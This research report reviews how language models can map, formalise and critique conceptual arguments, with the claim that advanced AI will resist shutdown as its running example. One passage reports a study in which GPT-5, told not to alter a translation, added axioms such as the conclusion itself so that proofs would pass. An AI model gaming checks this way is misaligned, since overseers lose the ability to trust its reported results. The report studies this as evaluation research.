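Researchers usually compare the machine's output with a reference version made by people. Precision is the share of the machine's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that it found. The hand-made map of the shutdown argument has five premises with nothing below them. If a model lists eight premises and four of them match these five, its precision is 4 ÷ 8, or 50%, and its recall is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%.

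F1 combines precision and recall into one number, here 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 + 0.8), or 0.62. It is low if either one is low, so a model can't get a good score by listing every sentence in the essay.

The score depends heavily on what counts as a match. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 46 tests of argument skills, accepts a stretch of text only if it is identical to the one in the reference, so a model that includes one extra word gets no credit. When models state claims in their own words, a person or a judge model has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

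The reference can also be incomplete. If its makers overlooked the premise that training gives AI systems goals resembling a random draw, a model that adds this premise gets a lower precision score, because the addition counts as an error even though the premise may be a crux.

### Why people disagree

Even careful people map the same text differently. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) gives the example of a passage on how AI systems will likely pursue self-preservation and resources, which could be catastrophic without careful alignment. One expert draws a single chain from advanced AI through unaligned goals to catastrophe. Another draws self-preservation, the pursuit of resources and the failure of alignment as three separate contributors. Both readings are reasonable, but rejecting the claim about self-preservation would weaken the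 only chain in the first map and remove just one of three contributors from the second.

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. If two people each choose between "supports" and "attacks", agree 80% of the time, and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.6 for the people who made its reference maps and treats this as a ceiling on how well a model could do.

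That can't be literally right, because kappa and F1 are different scales, and Gemechu and colleagues gave their models an easier multiple-choice version of the task. But human disagreement does limit scores. If two competent people would draw different maps, a model that matches one map will lose points when graded against the other. Above a certain level, a higher score may only mean that the model has learned one group's habits.

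### What the models can do

Early systems relied on features that researchers chose by hand, such as particular words and grammatical patterns. A classifier learned from labelled examples which features went with claims and which with premises. Later, neural networks learned the features themselves. Systems based on BERT, a language model from 2018, labelled each word as the beginning of a claim or premise, the inside of one, or neither. These systems needed labelled examples for every new task and often did badly on new kinds of text.

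General-purpose language models need only instructions and perhaps a few examples. Pietroń and colleagues tested several on sentences about eight controversial topics, such as nuclear energy and the death penalty. The models classified each sentence as an argument for a position, an argument against it, or no argument. GPT-5.2 was right 78% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Its F1 was 0.77, compared with 0.58 for an older system using BERT and 0.43 for one using an earlier kind of neural network. On a second collection, where every item was an argument for or against something, GPT-5.2 was right 92% of the time.

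The most common error was treating a neutral sentence as an argument. Pietroń and colleagues suggest that a model told to look for arguments reads too much into the text. Asking the same question in four different wordings and taking the majority answer helped most models, but it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on the harder collection by only about two points.

Sorting sentences by topic is much easier than building a map. Ajjour and colleagues tested eleven models on sixteen mining tasks, including marking the argumentative parts of a document, labelling claims and identifying relations. GPT-4.1 did best, with an average F1 of 0.60 after seeing four examples of each task. Without examples, it scored only 0.21 at marking the exact argumentative passages in informal web discussions, while a much smaller model trained specifically on those discussions scored 0.27. These low scores are probably due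 largely to the exact-match requirement, and a map can still be useful if a quotation starts a word too early.

Gemechu and colleagues tested whether models can follow an argument's structure. Their Argument Reasoning Tasks benchmark has 112,212 multiple-choice questions, built from sources such as student essays, medical abstracts and political debates. Each question removes part of an argument, such as a premise or an intermediate conclusion, and offers five ways to fill the gap, so guessing is right 20% of the time. GPT-4o had an average F1 of 0.54 on chains of reasoning, 0.50 on premises that work together, and 0.53 on premises that support a conclusion separately, but only 0.27 when one premise supported several conclusions.

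When GPT-4o had to write the missing part itself, its score fell to 0.26, even though the two human graders accepted any suitable answer. It often copied claims that were already in the argument. This test had only 95 questions and the graders agreed only moderately, but it is closer to what a mapmaker needs, because a new essay doesn't come with a list of five possible hidden premises. Even this version may be too easy, because the missing part was something the author had written, while people who make the shutdown argument usually leave its hidden premises unstated.

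The paper's conclusion that language models can't understand the structure of arguments seems too strong. GPT-4o did more than twice as well as guessing on most of the structures, and the models tested are now old. In a small comparison on one of the hardest tasks, choosing two separate premises for a conclusion, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 0.42 and GPT-4o scored 0.32.

### Reconstructing moral arguments

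The test closest to conceptual alignment work uses moral philosophy. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) took arguments from articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One concerns the "experience machine", which would guarantee a life of pleasure but cut its user off from reality. If it is rational to refuse the machine, pleasure can't be the only thing valuable for its own sake. The models received an excerpt from the article and either the premises or the conclusion, and had to supply the other.

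Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. Many of the lost points came from how they presented their answers. They often listed three to six conclusions when the reference had one. When the reference combined two claims into one, such as "deception and breaking promises are both wrong", models often stated each separately and got no credit for either. Some gave a more general conclusion than the one in the reference.

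Kierans and colleagues then told five models, most of them newer, how many premises to find. Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.49 to 0.67. This suggests the original scores understated what the models could do. But a researcher mapping a new essay doesn't know how many premises it has, and part of mapping it is deciding where one premise ends and the next begins.

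In another experiment, the models had to find the conclusion from the premises without seeing the excerpt. Most did about as well as before, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably better. Kierans and colleagues infer that the models already knew these famous arguments, but it may also be that the premises alone often make the conclusion obvious. Either way, a good score on this task doesn't show that a model has read the text closely. The shutdown argument is also famous, so if a new essay changes one premise of the usual version, a model might map the usual version anyway.

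These results are preliminary. A single model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote the reference arguments, and human review removed about a third of them. Agreement between the judge model and a human grader had a kappa of only 0.52. No human experts took the test, so it isn't clear what a good score would be. All the models in these studies date from before July 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### How small errors add up

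Suppose a model recovers each premise correctly 90% of the time and each link 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that a map with three premises and two links is entirely right is 0.9³ × 0.8², or about 47%. The map of the shutdown argument has seven boxes and six lines, so at the same rates the chance of getting all of it right is about 13%.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because one misreading can cause errors in several boxes and links. This makes a perfect map more likely, up to 80% in the small example, but the faulty maps contain more errors. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models did well on separate steps of preparing an argumentative essay but worse when they had to do the steps in sequence.

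Checking helps a lot. A reviewer who caught and corrected half of each kind of error would raise the 47% to about 69%.

### AMTAIR: from an essay to a probability network

Meyer's system, AMTAIR, automates the kind of modelling that the MTAIR project did by hand. It uses GPT-4 or Claude to turn an essay on AI risk into a Bayesian network. *AMTAIR*, the thesis chapter on the system, illustrates the process with a few sentences about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass:

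1. A program cleans up the text and picks out the parts that contain arguments.
2. The language model writes an outline in Argdown, a plain-text notation for arguments. Each cause goes below its effect and further to the right.
3. A program turns the outline into questions, such as how likely the grass is to be wet if it rains and the sprinkler is off.
4. The language model answers each question with a probability, taken from the text where possible and otherwise estimated.
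5. A program checks the result, builds the network and draws it.

The outline for this example has four lines. Rain appears twice because it wets the grass and also affects whether anyone runs the sprinkler.

```
[Wet grass]
  + [Rain]
  + [Sprinkler]
      + [Rain]
```

Separating the outline from the numbers lets a person correct the structure before the model estimates any probabilities. This is useful because the number of probabilities grows quickly as a claim gains causes. A claim with three causes, each either true or false, needs eight probabilities, one for every combination. For Carlsmith's argument about AI catastrophe, AMTAIR produced 23 boxes, 29 arrows and more than 100 probability questions.

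Unlike the map in this report's running example, the network has arrows that show what causes what, and Meyer's instructions ask the model for causes and effects. This suits a question such as how competition between companies affects the chance that they deploy an unsafe system. It doesn't suit the premise that an agent with a goal takes the action it expects will best serve that goal, because the premise doesn't cause anything. AMTAIR could therefore help with forecasts about AI risk but would miss much of the dispute about what a goal is.

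### AMTAIR and the hand-made versions

For comparison, Meyer asked two people with experience in formal logic to independently map a paper on near-term AI and existential risk. They agreed on about 85% of the main links and 70% of the boxes. Their probabilities correlated at about 0.6 and sometimes differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Each person took four to six hours, while AMTAIR took less than two minutes.

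Meyer reports that AMTAIR's structures had an F1 of about 0.75 to 0.80 on well-organised arguments and did about 20% worse on informal blog posts. Its probabilities were within 15 percentage points of expert estimates in 70% of cases. If these figures are right, AMTAIR's output matches human judgments about as closely as those judgments match each other.

However, there is little evidence for them. The thesis doesn't say which texts the scores came from or how many there were. The chapter on the system leaves comprehensive validation to future work and describes what an assessment "would likely reveal". It mentions 70–80% structural accuracy as a level that would make the system useful, not as a result. I would treat the speed as established and the accuracy as a promising estimate.

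Some probabilities in the printed examples also contradict each other. In the excerpt from Carlsmith's argument, the chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity is 20.8%. The chance of existential catastrophe is 95% if that happens and zero if it doesn't, which implies an overall chance of about 20%, but the network lists 5%. In the grass example, the overall probabilities for the sprinkler and the wet grass seem to be swapped. The network lists 45% for the sprinkler and 32% for wet grass, but its other numbers imply roughly the reverse. The system is supposed to check that its probabilities are consistent, so either the check didn't cover these cases or it failed.

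### Invented premises

When Meyer first asked a model for claims and the links between them, it made up boxes, apparently to fill what looked like gaps in the arguments. Later instructions limited it to explicit claims, but then it had trouble with relationships that the text only implied.

Mapmakers can avoid this conflict by asking the model for two passes. In the first pass, every box must come with a quotation from the essay. Vasileiou and colleagues propose something similar, linking each box to the passage it came from. In the second pass, the model may suggest hidden premises, which go on the map in a different colour so that nobody attributes them to the author.

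A program should compare each quotation with the original, character by character. Elguendouze and colleagues trained small models to copy out a text while marking its claims and premises, and the models occasionally changed, added or dropped words despite instructions to copy exactly. Even if a quotation matches, the box may misreport what it means, so someone should read the box and quotation side by side. They should do this without seeing the rest of the map, because it might make a doubtful reading look natural.

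Quotations can also reveal omissions, because a program can list every sentence that isn't quoted in any box and a reader can look through the list for missing claims. This tests the map's recall, in addition to the precision tested by checking the boxes.

### Charitable repairs

A model may also repair an argument while mapping it. Suppose an author writes that nearly every possible goal would lead a system to resist shutdown, so advanced AI systems will resist. The model might record the premise as "nearly every goal that training is likely to produce would lead a system to resist shutdown". This is a better argument, but the author didn't make it, and the map now hides the author's unsupported step from possible goals to the goals that training is likely to produce.

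An improved version of an argument should go on a separate map from the literal one, even though philosophers value charity and the improved version may be the one most worth discussing. For the literal map, *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) offers a useful pattern. It instructs a model to judge only what is in the passage and not to reconstruct an argument that the text doesn't make. It also allows the model to answer that the passage contains no argument, which may make the model less likely to read one into it.

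None of the benchmarks above measures how often models make such repairs, but researchers could test for them by deleting a premise from a passage, or changing "all" to "some", and asking the model to map both the original and the altered version. If the two maps are the same, the model is mapping a repaired argument instead of the one in the text. The same test would show whether the model is reproducing a famous argument from memory.

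### Lost qualifiers

A language model can easily drop words such as "likely", "may" and "by default" when it shortens a long sentence to fit in a box. If the conclusion of the shutdown argument lost "by default", an exception that the conclusion now allows would refute it.

Turning words into numbers can have the same effect. The text about the grass says that people "usually" don't run the sprinkler when it rains, and AMTAIR's example sets the chance that they do at 1%. Most people would take "usually" to allow far more exceptions than that. Meyer notes that reasonable readers might read "may intensify cyber warfare" as a probability anywhere from 40% to 70%.

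A program can search each quotation for qualifiers and flag any box that leaves one out. A reader then decides whether the omission matters. If the map includes probabilities, the author's words should stay next to each number, so that a critic can see whether the number's precision came from the author or the model.

Running the extraction several times also helps. According to Meyer's instructions, the author was probably clear where the maps agree, and the text may be ambiguous where they differ. Those differences are a good place for a reviewer with limited time to start. But runs of the same model can all make the same mistake, especially if it comes from a familiar version of the argument, so agreement between them doesn't replace comparing the maps with the text.

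## Testing a map with counterexamples, logic and consistency checks

A map can match its source text and still contain a bad argument. Software can look for flaws by translating the map into formal logic, by comparing the probabilities a language model gives to related claims, and by proposing counterexamples. Logic gives the firmest results, but they apply only to the translation, which may not mean what the author meant. Counterexamples are closer to what philosophers argue about, but human raters rejected about two thirds of the ones a language model wrote.

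### Putting the argument into logic

A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof that a conclusion follows from its premises. A model finder searches for a countermodel, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Provers are reliable, but as *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) points out, they need input in a precise logical format. In first-order logic, a standard language for statements about all or some things of a kind, the simplest version of the shutdown argument looks like this:

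| English | First-order logic |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI systems will pursue goals. | ∀x (Advanced(x) → Goal(x)) |
| Systems that pursue goals will resist shutdown. | ∀x (Goal(x) → Resists(x)) |
| Advanced AI systems will resist shutdown. | ∀x (Advanced(x) → Resists(x)) |

The symbol ∀x means "for every x", and the arrow means "if … then". A prover would confirm immediately that the last line follows from the other two.

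But suppose the translator suspects that "goal" has two meanings, and writes Competent(x) in the first line and Maximises(x) in the second. A model finder would return a countermodel containing a single system, which is advanced and competent but doesn't maximise anything or resist shutdown. The software can expose the ambiguity only if the translator has used two symbols, because the argument passes the validity check when one symbol covers both meanings.

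### The contradiction in Gödel's axioms

Theorem provers have had a clear success with the logician Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. The argument starts from axioms about "positive" properties, roughly those a perfect being should have. One axiom is that for every property, either it or its opposite is positive, but not both. Gödel defined a Godlike being as one that has all the positive properties, and argued from the axioms that such a being necessarily exists.

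The manuscript appeared in the early 1970s and became popular with philosophers. In 2013, the theorem prover Leo-II found a contradiction in the axioms that nobody had noticed in about forty years. Anything follows from contradictory premises, including the claim that no Godlike being exists, so the original axioms gave no support to the conclusion.

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that the prover's output took them a long time to understand and verify. They had to reconstruct it in Isabelle, a proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step. The result settled a sub-question about one set of axioms but not the larger question, because a version of the argument by the logician Dana Scott is consistent.

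### How a countermodel moved a dispute

Scott's version has a different problem, called modal collapse. It implies that whatever is true is necessarily true, so if it is raining today, it could not have been dry. In 2026, Odifreddi and Gomes argued that modal collapse is unavoidable in any theory where the positive properties form an "ultrafilter" generated by God. Roughly, this means that the positive properties are consistent with one another, that they include every property or its opposite, and that they are exactly the properties God has.

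In *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, Benzmüller (2026) refuted the general claim with a countermodel that has two possible worlds and a single being that exists in both. In each world, the positive properties are exactly the properties the being has there, which satisfies the definition of an ultrafilter. It is raining in the second world but not in the first. In the second world, "it is raining" is therefore true but not necessarily true, so there is no collapse.

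The countermodel also shows that the missing condition was "rigidity", meaning that a property that is positive in one world is also positive in every world possible from there. The property of existing while it rains breaks this condition, because it is positive in the second world but not in the first. Benzmüller proved that if the positive properties form an ultrafilter in each world, modal collapse happens exactly when positivity is rigid. If Odifreddi and Gomes meant the same ultrafilter in all worlds, their claim about Gödel's argument is correct. The remaining dispute is whether rigidity should count as part of the ultrafilter structure.

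Progress on a conceptual question can look like this. The countermodel settled a sub-question, and the proof identified a crux that had been hidden in the word "ultrafilter". Anthropic's Claude helped prepare the paper, especially its machine-checked part. But Benzmüller is an expert who has worked on this argument for years and reviewed every formal claim, so the example doesn't show what a model could do for someone less able to check its work.

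Benzmüller also corrects a misunderstanding about failed searches. Automated provers had failed to prove one step of Gödel's argument, that a Godlike being is possible, because the axioms they used guaranteed only that any two positive properties combine into another positive property. The step doesn't follow from those axioms, but the countermodel has infinitely many individuals. Model finders like the one Benzmüller used search only finite models, so they could not have found it. A mapmaker therefore can't conclude that an inference is sound because a search found no countermodel, or that it is unsound because a prover found no proof.

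The step does follow if any number of positive properties can be combined, which Gödel specified in a footnote. A translation that left out this footnote would make the argument look worse than it is.

### Language models as translators

Most philosophers can't write Isabelle code, so a language model that could reliably translate their arguments into it would be very useful. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 short logic problems in English. The models had to translate the premises into axioms for Lean, another proof assistant, and then prove that the conclusion was true or false, or report that they couldn't. When the models wrote the translation and proof together, Lean accepted 87–99% of their output. When they were free to choose their answer and gave a definite one, it was correct 94–98% of the time.

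Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether the models would cheat by changing the premises until a proof worked. They found no evidence of systematic cheating when the models did the whole task in one stage. When the researchers split the task into two stages and told the models not to change the translation in the second, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. In more than half of these cases, it added the conclusion as an axiom. A program can detect added axioms by comparing the axioms before and after the second stage.

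Some of the additions might be useful on a map. In 17 cases, GPT-5 added an axiom expressing common knowledge that the problem hadn't stated. That makes the proof unfaithful to the text, but a mapmaker could treat the axiom as a possible hidden premise.

DeepSeek-R1's mistakes were harder to catch because they happened during translation. In one problem, the conclusion was about "a design by Max", but the model translated it as "a design that Max adores". The resulting proof was valid, and a judge model that reviewed the translation missed the error.

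Longer texts are much harder to translate. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tested models on a logic textbook, and the best ones passed only 20.3% of the time. When the models revised their work in response to error messages, the proof assistant accepted more of their code, but no more of the translations were correct. An error message can point out a missing bracket, but not that "some" has become "all". Newer models may do considerably better, but they would get no more help from the error messages.

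Kim and colleagues also used a test that would work well on maps. They asked the models to prove each conclusion in one run and its opposite in another. If both attempts succeed, either the two translations differ or the premises contradict each other. In one of their two collections, the test exposed seven problems whose published premises were contradictory, the same kind of flaw Leo-II found in Gödel's axioms.

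### What a checked proof leaves open

Yin (2026) explains in *Grading the Graders* why better proof checking can't remove the translation problem. A proof assistant has a kernel, a program that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. The kernel takes the statement being proved as given, so if a language model wrote that statement, nothing in the proof shows that it correctly translates the original claim.

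Yin grades verification methods from L0 to L5 according to where the standard comes from and what a pass guarantees. At L0, a model checks its work against a standard it made up. At L4, a formal system guarantees the result for a whole domain. L5 would be a guarantee for any question, which Yin argues is impossible. The same system can be at L4 for the claim that a theorem has a proof and at L0 for the claim that the answer is correct. A Lean proof of the shutdown argument would be in this position if a language model had decided what Goal(x) meant.

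The grades are somewhat uncertain, but the point about the kernel doesn't depend on them. When Yin asked language models to classify verification methods by the same rules, their agreement with Yin's own classifications had a kappa of only about 0.43 to 0.55.

In Yin's view, a second language model is not an independent check on the translation either, because it tends to make the same kinds of mistake as the first. There is rarely an approved translation to compare it with. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, note that a single informal argument can have many valid formal versions, and that experts can't validate translations on a large scale. The person who made the argument can at least read each formal premise in plain English and say whether they meant it.

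Definitions need the same attention as premises. *Formal Verification of Axiom-Free Gödelian Ontological Argument and Trinity Necessity Proof* presents a proof in Isabelle that adds no axioms to the underlying logic. The proof still relies on defined concepts such as "H-Optimality", which is supposed to capture "a truth so certain that no more certain truth can be conceived". A sceptic can accept every step of the proof but deny that the definition captures this.

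Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, in *A Case Study on Computational Hermeneutics*, treat this as an advantage. They formalised an argument for God's existence by the philosopher E. J. Lowe and argue that computers can help people understand arguments as well as verify them. Better understanding seems the best reason to formalise a conceptual argument. A translator has to decide whether to represent "goal" with one symbol or two, and people may learn more from that decision than from the proof that follows.

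### Rules that allow exceptions

The logical version of the shutdown argument leaves out the words "by default", so a single system that accepts shutdown would refute it. Most conceptual arguments rely on rules that allow exceptions, which logicians call defeasible rules. Someone can reasonably draw a conclusion from such a rule, then withdraw that conclusion after learning more.

Suppose the rule is that systems with long-term goals resist shutdown, and somebody applies it to a particular system. A critic can attack the argument in several ways:

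- Undermining attacks a premise. The system has no long-term goal.
- Rebutting gives a reason for the opposite conclusion. The system has accepted shutdown in every test so far.
- Undercutting denies that the rule applies in this case. Developers trained the system not to mind being shut down.

If the training turns out to have failed, the undercutting objection no longer applies and the original conclusion is restored. Argumentation software can compute which conclusions remain after all the objections and replies, provided someone has specified the rules and which reasons take priority.

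*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) used such software to write and mark 1,440 problems of 12 kinds. In some, a model has to work out which conclusions survive, and in others it has to add an objection or a defence that changes the result. The best of 18 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 82.4% of the problems completely right. Its score fell from 88.1% on the five levels with the simplest structures to 76.5% on the five with the most complex.

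The same model did much worse at explaining why a conclusion fails, which requires finding where its support breaks down and which objections are responsible. It was completely right only 57.5% of the time, although it averaged 93.6 out of 100 with partial credit. Nearly right answers still make work for a map's reviewer, who has to check the whole diagnosis to find the one objection the model misjudged.

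Deveci and colleagues trained a small model on fresh problems, using the software's marking as the reward, and its overall success rate rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. The rate rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on tasks that involve changing an argument to get a desired result, but only from 16.4% to 26.6% on tasks that involve analysing an argument. On a separate benchmark, the model almost never revised an earlier conclusion when new evidence called for it, and training didn't change this. A model trained this way might become good at producing objections without becoming much better at recognising which ones succeed.

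Deveci and colleagues didn't test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, and almost all the problems were written in symbols rather than prose, so the results don't show how well the leading models would handle an essay.

For a finished map, it makes more sense to calculate which conclusions survive with the software than to ask a language model. But the software needs a ranking of which reasons are stronger, and people who disagree about the shutdown argument often disagree about that ranking. For example, they may disagree about whether a good record in tests outweighs a theoretical reason to expect resistance. The software can show what follows from each ranking, but it can't determine which is right. The result can also depend on whether the convention is to compare arguments by their last steps or by their weakest parts.

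### Comparing a model's answers with each other

Consistency checks test whether a model's answers to related questions fit together. A program can run them without a full translation into logic, even if nobody knows the right answers. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) does this for questions like those in alignment. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) ask a model for the probability of some claim A, and ask a separate instance of the same model for the probability that A and B are both true. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because A is true whenever both are.

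Suppose one instance gives a 60% chance that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, and another gives a 70% chance that they will pursue goals and resist shutdown. At least one of these answers must be wrong. Because the instances don't see each other's answers, neither can adjust its number to fit the other's.

ACCoRD has nearly 14,000 of these constraints, of 18 types. Some concern preferences instead of probabilities. A language model wrote the constraints and an automated system checked them. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567 by hand, about 4% of the total, and used only those for their main results.

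On ACCoRD, random guessing would score 0 and perfect consistency would score 100. As of August 2026, the highest-scoring model was still well below 100, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain about when models would reach it. ACCoRD makes up a fifth of their Conceptual Reasoning Index, on which the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. By contrast, *LogiConBench* (2026) reports that leading models already exceeded 95% accuracy on earlier tests of logical consistency. Those tests are scored differently, but models that can follow the rules of logic in simple cases still seem to break them when they estimate probabilities for conceptual claims.

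Reviewers can apply the same idea to a map. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, and a 70% chance that they will resist shutdown if they do. The chance that they will both pursue goals and resist is then 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Systems without goals might also resist, which could add up to 20 percentage points. The probability of the conclusion, that advanced AI systems will resist shutdown, must therefore be between 56% and 76%. If another instance of the model puts it at 40%, a reviewer knows that something in this argument unit needs attention.

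Two instances of a model may contradict each other because of ambiguous wording. If one interprets "goal" loosely and the other strictly, their answers can conflict even though each is sensible on its own reading. A reviewer should check for this before blaming the model's reasoning, and may find an ambiguity that everyone had missed.

Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistent answers as a warning that people shouldn't trust a model's reasoning on those questions by default. But consistent answers can still be wrong, for instance if a model has absorbed a single school of thought, including its mistakes. And a consistency check can only compare claims already on the map, so it won't reveal a missing premise.

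### The counterexample game

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a case it gets wrong. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus proposes that justice is paying one's debts. Socrates asks about a friend who lends someone a weapon, goes mad and then wants it back. Philosophy students sometimes play this as a game in which one person defines a concept, another offers a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition.

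In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models challenge and repair definitions of 20 concepts, including "friend", "expert", "to lie" and "to forgive". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition of each. One instance of a model then described a counterexample, another instance repaired the definition, and these two steps repeated. In one version, Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for 10 rounds. In another, three models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds.

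Five people judged 60 of the counterexamples from early rounds of the Opus games. They were Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus, acting as a judge model, accepted 60%. These figures, together with the number of disagreements, imply the following split across the 300 human judgements:

| | Human accepted | Human rejected |
|---|---|---|
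| Opus accepted | 84 | 96 |
| Opus rejected | 12 | 108 |

The human agreed with 90% of Opus's decisions to reject a counterexample, but with only 47% of its decisions to accept one. A mapmaker could therefore use a judge model like Opus to throw out bad counterexamples, but would still have to read the ones it accepts.

Human judgement isn't a very firm standard here. Kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, all below the 0.42 between Opus and the human majority. Everyone accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to "A game is an activity done for fun," but other cases divided the raters. One definition of "to accuse" was "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted it and one thought the definition handled it correctly. The fifth noticed that the definition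 was ambiguous, since it could mean saying that someone did something that happens to be wrong, or saying that what they did was wrong.

The last of the five responses is probably the most useful, because it draws a new distinction. A mapmaker who recorded only whether most raters had accepted the counterexample would lose that distinction.

### Longer definitions, but not better ones

Counterexamples from the early rounds were accepted most often. In the Opus games, the judge model accepted 69% of the first counterexamples but only 17–30% of those from the last five rounds. In the games between different models, the share fell from 48% at the start to 9% at the end. Since Opus accepted about twice as many counterexamples as people did, the true shares of valid counterexamples are probably lower.

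In the 50-round games, the definitions still grew from an average of 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of their accuracy rose slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while its ratings of their conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. Drucker and Mahowald had told the models not to simply list exceptions, but many of the repairs did. Showing the models all the earlier rounds didn't help.

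Some definitions also went back and forth. The requirement that an expert understand principles, rather than just know a lot, came and went about four times per game. The same could easily happen with "goal", where one repair might introduce the strict sense and a later one restore the loose sense. A map that records why someone added each condition would make such a reversal easier to notice.

The experiment doesn't show that people would do better. Philosophers have improved some definitions over long periods, but Drucker and Mahowald didn't test any under the same conditions. The accuracy ratings also came from the same model that accepted too many counterexamples. Models released since then may produce better counterexamples and repairs. But for now, there is little reason to run the loop for more than two or three rounds without a person stepping in.

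### One round on "having a goal"

Suppose the first definition is "A system has a goal if it reliably brings about a particular outcome." A model might generate the counterexample of a river, which reliably reaches the sea but has no goal. Most people would accept this counterexample, so the definition is too broad.

A poor repair would add "and is not a river or other natural process". This handles the example without explaining what makes rivers different, so the next counterexample will require another exception. A better repair is "A system has a goal if it compares possible actions and takes the one it expects to do most to bring about a particular outcome." This excludes rivers because they don't compare actions. It also corrects a mistake that the river example didn't reveal, which was to exclude those who have a goal but don't reliably achieve it, such as someone who keeps trying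 and failing to give up smoking.

The model might then bring up a chess program that considers only chess moves. Under the new definition, the program has the goal of winning, which seems acceptable, so it isn't a counterexample to the definition. But the program won't resist being switched off, because blocking the switch isn't one of the actions it considers. This is an objection to the shutdown argument's premise that systems that pursue goals will resist shutdown by default. The mapmaker should put it under that premise instead of repairing the definition again. People can then argue about whether advanced AI systems will consider actions outside their assigned task, which matters more to the shutdown argument than whether the chess program has a goal.

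## Rating arguments when nobody knows the right answer

A language model can write hundreds of objections to the shutdown argument in an afternoon, but most will be bad, so someone has to pick out the few that belong on the map. Experts with a detailed rubric can rate objections fairly consistently, and the best judge models come fairly close to the experts' ratings. But one researcher supplied nearly all of those ratings, so a model that matches them may only have learned that researcher's standards.

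The main resource is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which Cooper and colleagues built on the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, especially in context. Each item contains a position, an objection to it, and expert ratings of the objection. A position can be a single claim or a whole blog post, and the topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. The version in their September 2025 paper had 951 objections to 442 positions, and language models wrote about half of the objections. The August 2026 release has 1,461 objections to 560 positions.

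### Seven scores for one objection

Raters give each objection seven scores from 0 to 1.

| Score | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the objection refute those claims? |
| Correctness | How much of the objection is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what it means? |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument? |
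| Single issue | Does it stick to one point? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

Centrality multiplied by strength estimates how much of the position an objection refutes. Suppose an argument relies on the premise that training gives AI systems goals resembling a random draw, and a critic objects that developers choose what to train for. The argument fails without this premise, so the centrality is 1. If the objection removes 60% of a reader's confidence in the premise, its strength is 0.6, and the product is also 0.6. Another critic might point out that today's chess programs accept shutdown. This objection is true, so its correctness is 1, but the product is close to 0 because the objection hardly affects a claim about advanced AI.

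Centrality can also fall between 0 and 1. Suppose either of two independent premises is enough to establish a conclusion, and each has a 50% chance of being true. The conclusion then has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting one premise lowers this to 50%, a drop of a third, so an objection to that premise has a centrality of about 0.33.

Raters start with the product as the overall score, then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors. A perfect refutation might get only 0.5 if it is buried in a rambling text full of mistakes.

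Several rules would be useful for any map. An appeal to authority adds no strength, and neither does a general complaint that the position doesn't justify its claims. If a position has two equally plausible readings, an objection that refutes only one gets a very low score. An objection to the shutdown argument that works only for the loose sense of "goal" would therefore score low.

Raters often couldn't tell whether an objection was central but weak or strong but peripheral. For example, a critic might say that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails some vital criterion. Suppose it does fail the criterion, but the criterion isn't important. The objection is central but weak if its target is approval voting as a whole, and strong but peripheral if its target is the claim that approval voting meets the criterion. The product of centrality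 and strength is the same either way, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the products. A map removes much of this ambiguity because the mapmaker has to attach each objection to a particular box.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that nobody can derive a claim about what ought to be from claims about what is. One position in LMCA purports to do exactly that:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
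2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One objection is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Another is that premise 2 contains a hidden one, because it implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia thinks people ought to do something, they ought to do it. Three experts rated both objections, and Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the first.

| | Objection to premise 1, experts | Objection to premise 1, Opus 4 | Objection to premise 2, experts |
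|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
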